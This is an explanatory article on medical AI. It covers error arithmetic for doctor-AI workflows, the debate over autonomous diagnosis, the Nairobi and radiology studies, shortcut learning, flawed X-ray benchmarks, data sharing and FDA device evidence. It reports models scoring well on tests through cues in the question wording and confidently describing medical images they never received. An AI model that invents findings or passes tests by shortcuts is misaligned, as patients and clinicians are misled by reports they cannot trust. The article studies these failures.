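| Software's view | X-rays | Errors by AI alone | Errors by doctor alone | Errors by doctor reviewing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly normal | 500 | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| Unclear | 400 | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Almost certainly abnormal | 100 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
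| **Total** | **1,000** | **100** | **110** | **101** |

In the first group, the reviewing doctor corrects three of the software's five errors but wrongly overrules it on 10 of the 495 X-rays it got right, so errors rise from 5 to 12. In the last group, the doctor corrects three errors and introduces two, so errors fall from 5 to 4.

A doctor's review reduces errors only if it corrects more wrong answers than it introduces. In the first group, the software is right 99 times for every time it is wrong, so the doctor has to be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. In the unclear group, about 3.4 times is enough. As software improves, doctors therefore have to get better at telling its wrong answers from its right ones to avoid adding errors.

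Case allocation uses the best reader for each group, so AI alone reads the first, a doctor alone reads the second and both read the third. That gives 5 + 80 + 4 = 89 errors, and the doctor reads 500 X-rays instead of 1,000.

In the other two workflows, a doctor interprets every X-ray, so the baseline is the 110 errors a doctor makes alone. With AI first, suppose the prepared history prevents 12 errors but mistakes in it cause four new ones, leaving 102. The doctor could prevent some of those four by checking the original records, but this would use up some of the time saved. With doctor first, suppose the software introduces ten mistakes while drafting reports and the doctor catches nine, leaving 111, so this workflow saves time but doesn't improve accuracy. Review works well here because the doctor has just read the scan and knows what the report should contain.

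Counting errors equally can also give the wrong answer. The software called the whole first group normal, so its five errors are all missed disease. The doctor's review catches three of these but adds ten false alarms. In the X-ray experiment, the median radiologist's decisions implied that a false alarm was half as bad as a missed finding. At that rate the review is not worth doing, though it might well be if the disease were an early cancer.

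### The rival positions

The main medical bodies want AI in a supporting role. The American Medical Association calls it "augmented intelligence" to emphasize this role, and the American College of Physicians holds that AI "should not replace physician decision-making". Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, discussed his book *A Giant Leap* with KevinMD (2026). In it, he predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

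An August 2026 essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, discusses all of these positions and rejects them. Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues (2026) argue that AI already equals or beats doctors at five tasks: gathering medical information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who depend on it lose skills. Once AI is consistently better alone, they argue, a doctor assigned to catch its errors will probably make care worse. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that practising physicians sharply disagree. It also identifies two of the essay's authors as the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health-technology executive Neal Khosla.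 Their occupations give readers reason to look closely at the evidence.

*Beyond autonomy* (2026), from a Northwestern University radiology laboratory, argues the opposite, that medicine needs "AI teammates, not AI doctors". It says people should supply judgement, empathy and accountability, while software gathers data and writes notes. But it accepts autonomous AI for routine, low-risk work such as reporting normal chest X-rays. Rajpurkar and Topol give the same example, so the two sides disagree less about radiology than their slogans suggest. Emanuel and his co-authors support much more autonomy for AI than Rajpurkar does. He told RSNA that the evidence favours neither full assistance nor "complete automation".

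### What 106 experiments show, and 420 papers since

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation). The combination did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

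In October 2026 the same team reported an automated update covering generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers and found that people with AI did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

The first number supports giving doctors AI if a doctor has to make the decision anyway, while the second supports the JAMA essay if AI may decide alone, at least where AI outperforms the doctor. But only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update included AI working alone, and most of the evidence is not about patients.

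The update also found better results when people and AI divided the work, as Rajpurkar and Topol recommend. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding is a good reason to test role separation before adopting it everywhere.

### From written cases to patients

Much of the JAMA essay's evidence comes from simulations and difficult written cases. According to Medical Economics, the essay's examples include AMIE, a Google system that outperformed doctors in simulated examinations. The Northwestern laboratory objects that AMIE worked only by text, with unlimited time and no real patients.

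*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that tested AI only as an assistant. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a GPT-4o tool that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart problem she would otherwise have missed.

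Over the whole trial, any benefit was too small to detect. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so a modest benefit is possible. Expert reviewers found the officers' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more appropriate with AI, but these improvements did not clearly make patients healthier.

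The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. They rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases. In 71.6% of cases, the experts thought the officer's decision about the advice was unjustified. This looks like automation neglect in ordinary practice. But about 4% of the advice was at least somewhat unsafe, and if the software had acted alone, nobody would have been there to stop it from following that advice.

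### Whether doctors can learn when to trust AI

Before the X-ray experiment, the radiologists saw 50 examples of the AI's output and had to answer questions about how it worked. They still used it badly, so a short course is probably not enough.

Long experience with AI does change how radiologists use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, with no change in patient deaths.

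That is encouraging for Wachter's side, but agreeing with the AI more often doesn't necessarily make radiologists more accurate. They would reject fewer of its findings if they had learned when it was right, but also if they had stopped checking. Some still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted almost all of them, so at least some radiologists were probably misjudging the AI.

### Who answers for errors

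An assistive system leaves responsibility with the doctor who signs the report. Under case allocation, no doctor sees the X-rays that the software clears. Rajpurkar and Topol propose a certification system, perhaps run by independent bodies, because they think judging how AI works in a hospital goes beyond the FDA's usual role. Certification would help decide which systems may work alone, but it would not determine whether the hospital or the manufacturer must compensate a patient whose cancer the software missed.

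The JAMA essay's argument about accuracy doesn't settle this either. A hospital might keep a reviewing doctor so that someone is accountable, even if the review adds errors. Patients would then get worse diagnoses, and it would be better to make the hospital or manufacturer liable directly.

### A trial that could decide

Neither Goh's trial nor the Nairobi study let AI make decisions about real patients. A decisive trial would randomly assign patients to doctors using AI, case allocation or AI alone. Chest X-rays would be a sensible place to start, because software in Europe already clears normal ones. Researchers would check diagnoses against later scans and medical records, and count both false alarms and missed disease.

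Such a trial would need about 117,000 patients, 39,000 in each of three groups, to distinguish a rate of two serious misses per 1,000 patients from a rate of three. This assumes the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

A radiologist could reread every X-ray in all three groups a few days later to protect patients from missed disease. The trial would then measure missed disease well but deaths poorly, because the second reading would prevent some deaths. If AI alone made the fewest serious errors, the JAMA essay would be right about X-rays. If case allocation led to the fewest, Rajpurkar and Topol would be right. If doctors using AI made the fewest, the result would support Wachter and the medical bodies. Consultations would need a separate trial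 in which the AI questions the patients itself.

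## What he says makes medical AI safe to use

A trial of AI against doctors is worth running only if the software has learned to recognise disease. Rajpurkar discovered in January 2018 how easily it can learn something else, and he described the experience five years later in *Dr. Pranav Rajpurkar on AI and Radiology*.

### The blood-clot detector

Rajpurkar's team had built software that could train a model on almost any kind of medical image in a day or two. They gave it ultrasound scans labelled for blood clots in the deep veins. The model scored an AUC of 0.95, and Rajpurkar thought he had another success.

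The team then checked which part of each image had most influenced the model and found it was the top right corner, where the scanner prints information about itself. The scans came from two kinds of machine. Staff used one kind for screening, and almost none of those patients had a clot. Scans from the other kind always showed one, so the model could score well just by telling the machines apart.

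The team cropped out the corner and expected the score to fall, but it was 0.95 again. This time the model had learned to rely on small crosses just to the left or right of the clot. The team had been talking to radiologists, but now they went to the hospital and asked the sonographers, who take the scans. The sonographers explained that when they find a clot, they mark it with two crosses to measure it.

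Both failures are examples of *shortcut learning*, in which a model reaches the right answer from a clue that has nothing to do with the disease. A test score cannot reveal a shortcut if the test scans contain the same clue. When the clue has only two values, such as machine A or machine B, the AUC is simple to work out:

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. In an invented example, 95% of scans with a clot and 5% of scans without one come from machine B. If a model flags every scan from machine B, its AUC, here the average of sensitivity and specificity, is (0.95 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.95. At a hospital that owns only machine B, the model flags everyone, and its AUC is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, no better than chance.

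Rajpurkar concluded that developers have to understand the "data generating process", meaning who produced the data, with what equipment and for what purpose. The sonographers also showed him that they could make a clot look like a healthy vein, or the reverse, by changing how they scanned. Even a model that ignored the corner and the crosses would have depended on the sonographer's technique.

### Passing an X-ray test without the X-rays

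Rajpurkar's own laboratory helped produce a test with a similar problem, *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. The language model GPT-4o wrote the questions and the four possible answers from radiologists' reports, without using the images. On a sample of 200 cases, the AI model MedGemma got 83.84% right and the best of three radiology residents got 77.27%. Pal and colleagues called this a milestone at which AI overtook human experts.

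In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the ReXVQA questions with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote plausible explanations describing X-rays it had never received.

Asadi and colleagues attribute the score to hidden cues in the wording and structure of the questions, though they do not identify the cues. Radiologists had reviewed samples of the ReXVQA questions for clinical quality, but a reviewer who reads one question at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across 100,000 of them.

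If a model can beat doctors on this test without seeing any images, then beating them on it is not evidence of reading X-rays better than they do, so MedGemma's score doesn't support the milestone claim. This doesn't prove that MedGemma ignored the X-rays. The text-only model had also practised on questions from the same source, which the residents presumably had not.

Other tests have the same weakness to different degrees. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of chest X-ray questions correctly, a higher score than two of the models that were given the images. But the best model with images scored 68.8%, so some models do use the X-ray.

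Asadi and colleagues propose giving each model the questions without the images, discarding every question that any model answers correctly, and comparing the models on the rest. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from three other tests. On one of them, which covers microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. With five options per question, that is below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because the filter keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Scores on the remaining questions can rank models against each other, as Asadi and colleagues say, but they understate how well each model interprets images.

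A more immediate danger is that models can describe images they never received. When Asadi and colleagues asked leading models from 2025 about images without attaching them, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than not when asked to diagnose non-existent medical scans. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, a model like this could still report melanoma.

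### Whether a model works at the next hospital

Rajpurkar's main claim about safety is that the most important question is whether a model generalises, meaning that it stays accurate on new patients, in new places and in new clinical settings. In 2023 he said that the public had no way to measure this, and that the only evidence was anecdotal, from companies that had to retrain their products when they took them to new hospitals.

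The well-known failure of the Epic Sepsis Model supports him. More than half of American hospitals had installed this software to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An outside evaluation, cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

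A model may not need to work everywhere if each hospital tests and adjusts it before use. That is reasonable for a large teaching hospital, but a small one may have neither the staff nor enough cases to do it.

More seriously, testing at many hospitals catches only the shortcuts that differ between them. It would have exposed the clot detector's reliance on the machine label, but it might well have missed the crosses, because sonographers elsewhere measure clots too. The ReXVQA images came from several American health systems, and the text-only model still found a shortcut. Rajpurkar's two lessons are therefore separate requirements, and even after a model passes a test at 50 hospitals, someone still needs to ask how the scans came to look as they do.

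### Medical AI Data for All

His remedy is Medical AI Data for All, or MAIDA. Each participating hospital shares a small number of scans, Rajpurkar's laboratory puts them into a standard form, and anyone can then check whether a model fails in a particular place. VentureBeat's *The future of AI and medical imaging from Nvidia to Harvard* reported his explanation that hospitals rarely share images now because of worries about data security, dependence on particular vendors and the cost of infrastructure.

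Rajpurkar Lab's *MAIDA* describes three tasks. Two concern the position of breathing tubes, in adults and in newborns, and the third is detecting pneumonia in emergency departments. The project published its framework in The Lancet Digital Health, and HTN's *Journal establishes framework for global medical-imaging data sharing* reported that it was collecting 100 scans from a number of hospitals. The project's page mentions sharing datasets from around the world but lists none to download, so MAIDA appears to have released a plan but not yet the public test Rajpurkar promised.

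A hundred scans would also reveal only large failures. The laboratory puts the rate of misplaced breathing tubes at 7% to 15.5%, so 100 X-rays might include ten. If a model found eight of the ten, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Pooling results from 50 such hospitals would narrow the range to within a few percentage points of 80%. However, that figure would describe only the average hospital, and MAIDA's purpose is to find the hospitals that differ from it.

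Rajpurkar's group has released much more data elsewhere. In *ReXGradient-160K*, Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025) published 160,000 chest X-ray studies with their reports, from 109,487 patients at 79 sites. Anyone who signs a licence can use them. The group holds back another 10,000 studies, from 67 sites, to score models on a public leaderboard called ReXrank. Developers cannot train on these studies, which makes the leaderboard the closest thing to the public test he said was missing. But all the patients were scanned in the United States, and the team's agreement with the data supplier required it to shrink each released image to a quarter of its original dimensions, which could hide small abnormalities.

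### Opening patients' records by default

MAIDA's staff have to persuade hospitals one at a time to share data. Asked in 2023 for his most controversial opinion, Rajpurkar said researchers should have easy access to de-identified medical data, perhaps by default, and patients should consent by default instead of project by project. He did not think privacy was a very good reason to keep the data closed. He also objected to hospitals selling it, and suggested that with infinite resources the right thing might be to buy it all and make it free.

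This follows from his view of safety, since nobody can check a model on patients whose records they can't access. Asking permission for every project could also skew the data if some groups refuse more often than others.

The privacy objection is that removing names does not make a detailed record anonymous. Rajpurkar wants researchers to have an overall picture of each patient, but a fuller picture makes the person easier to recognise. Zhang and colleagues replaced names and moved each patient's dates by up to a year, using the same shift for all of that patient's dates so that researchers could follow changes over time. This kept the gaps between visits intact, so someone who knew when a patient had been scanned could look for a match. No one can recall a dataset after strangers have downloaded it. Rajpurkar accepted that developers could not yet fully de-identify some data, and hoped for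 technical ways round the problem.

The objection about consent would remain even if the technology were perfect. A patient who never hears about the arrangement hasn't agreed to it, and might mind who profits. The X-rays in ReXGradient-160K came from Gradient Health, a private company that makes health data available for commercial research. It supplied the data for a free resource, but some patients would want a say in the rest of its business.

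Nightingale, a platform for medical research data, offers a compromise. According to Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022), it removes identifying details and lets verified researchers work with the records on its own cloud system. This is slower than an open download, but the platform controls who has access. Rajpurkar's default seems defensible for single X-rays if patients can easily opt out, but Nightingale's approach is much safer for linked records covering years of someone's life.

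### Who should check and supply the tools

In the same interview, Rajpurkar said companies have good commercial reasons to make AI more capable but may have little incentive to ask whether it is fair. He argued that academics would have to ask that question, and that industry must not influence whether such studies take place.

Rajpurkar hoped free tools would replace commercial products. Anyone could inspect or modify the code, as with open-source operating systems, and hospitals could swap one tool for another or take a majority vote among several. The vote would help only if the models made different mistakes. Models trained on the same public scans could all learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

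A year later he co-founded a2z Radiology AI out of a conviction, according to his website, that "true radiologist-level AI could be unlocked". AuntMinnie's *A2z raises $4.5M in seed round for CT triage system* lists Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's firm, among the investors. Khosla co-wrote the JAMA essay in favour of autonomous AI.

### What a2z may sell

The company's product, a2z-Unified-Triage, does much less than the JAMA essay envisages. The FDA cleared it on November 24, 2025. Its clearance letter, reproduced in Innolitics' *K252366 · A2z Radiology Ai, Inc. · QAS · Nov 24, 2025 · Radiology*, covers CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis in adults aged 22 and over. The software flags seven findings:

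- an inflamed gallbladder
- an inflamed pancreas
- an unruptured bulge in the body's main artery
- inflamed pouches in the bowel wall
- free air in the abdomen, often a sign of a perforated bowel
- a kidney swollen with urine
- a blocked small bowel

It is a *triage device*, which reorders the radiologist's queue but does not make the diagnosis. FDA rules require such software to leave every scan in the queue and forbid it to mark a location on the original image. A radiologist still reads every scan in full, so if the software misses a blocked bowel, the patient waits for the normal reading, perhaps a little longer because flagged scans go first. If an autonomous system missed it, no radiologist would be scheduled to read the scan. The product therefore involves none of the independent reading that Rajpurkar and Topol propose under role separation.

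The company tested the software on 675 scans from 12 sites, using two radiologists' readings as the correct answer and a third to settle disagreements. For five findings, the AUC was between 0.976 and 0.995. The software did less well on free air, where it caught 89.3% of cases and correctly passed 88.6% of the other scans at the balanced setting.

With those figures, a smaller share of the software's flags would be right where the condition is rarer. In the test, 112 of the 675 scans showed free air, so about 61% of flags would have been right. Suppose that in ordinary use only 10 scans in 1,000 show it. The software would flag about nine of them, along with 113 scans that don't, so only one flag in 14 would be right. A radiologist who kept reading flagged scans first would soon have reason to share Langlotz's worry about triage tools.

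The 12 sites make this a better test than one at a single hospital. The test scans were separate from those used in development, but they could still have come from the same hospitals. Rajpurkar considers whether the hospitals were new to the model the most important question. The FDA did not require a trial with patients. It cleared the product through its 510(k) pathway, under which a company shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The earlier device was a triage product for head scans, according to Innolitics' *Analysis of K252366 a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025), a commentary by a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance.

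The company has larger plans. In March 2025 Rajpurkar and Michael Moritz were guests on *Scaling AI for Real-World Radiology Workflows*, an episode of the podcast of the journal Radiology: Artificial Intelligence. RSNA (2025) lists its topics as building models "that detect every disease" and fitting AI into clinical work. The episode description also mentions the "entrepreneurial journey" of bringing technology to medical imaging. Eight months later the company had clearance for seven findings. AuntMinnie also reported a company study in which AI-drafted reports cut reporting time by 17.8%. This is useful evidence on speed, but it comes from the seller.

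### The commercial interest

Rajpurkar is open about his role at a2z on his website, where "Co-founder" comes before his Harvard title, but he is less consistent elsewhere. As described earlier, Doctor Penguin's summary of his article on role separation left the role out. ReXGradient-160K, published after he started the company, discloses two co-authors' shares in Gradient Health but not his role at a2z. The omission probably did little harm, since the dataset is free to a2z's competitors and contains chest X-rays, not abdominal CT scans. But he argued in 2023 for keeping industry's influence out of safety research, and readers can judge that influence only if they know about it.

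There is still a good case for building a product. Someone has to connect the software to the hospital's systems, keep it secure, fix it when it breaks and answer to the regulator, and few university laboratories have the money or staff for that. Rajpurkar was never as opposed to business as his hopes for free software suggest, and he made part of this case himself in 2023, when he told doctors to find a partner to build the tool they needed. He hoped they would then adopt a "commercial solution" that was safe and could spread widely.

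Rajpurkar wanted the people who check medical AI products to be independent, and he gave up that independence himself when he started a company. He could recover some of it by letting an outside academic group test a2z's software on scans from hospitals whose data wasn't used to develop it, and publish the results whatever they are.

### 1,357 devices and three tests on patients

Few companies can show anything like that. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025, and found 34 linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, although their own table classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials of any kind.

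The true numbers are probably somewhat higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in FDA summaries, so they would have missed unregistered trials and registered ones without a link. Even if they missed nine in ten trials, about three-quarters of the devices would still have no trial. They also had no comparison with ordinary medical devices, many of which reach the market by the same 510(k) route.

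Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Most of the trials measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in for patients' health, and only three reported results by race or ethnicity. This fits Rajpurkar's warning that industry has little reason to study fairness. He said academics would have to do this work, but they sponsored only two of the trials, one of them in partnership.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to test medical AI before clearance, first on diverse stored data and then in a working clinic with at least 500 patients. After clearance, they want trials of at least 2,000 patients that measure patients' health. The first two steps would catch many shortcuts and failures to generalise, but the 2,000-patient minimum is too low for most radiology software. With 1,000 patients in each group and a death rate of 5%, a trial could reliably detect a benefit only if the AI cut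 deaths by almost half.
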